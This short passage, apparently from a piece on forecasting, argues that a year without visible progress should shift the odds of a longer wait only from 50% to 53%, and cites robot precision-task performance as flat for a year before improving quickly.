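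One year without visible progress should change the forecast very little, raising the chance of the longer wait only from 50% to 53%. Robots' performance on precision tasks, for example, was flat for a year and then improved rapidly over three months.
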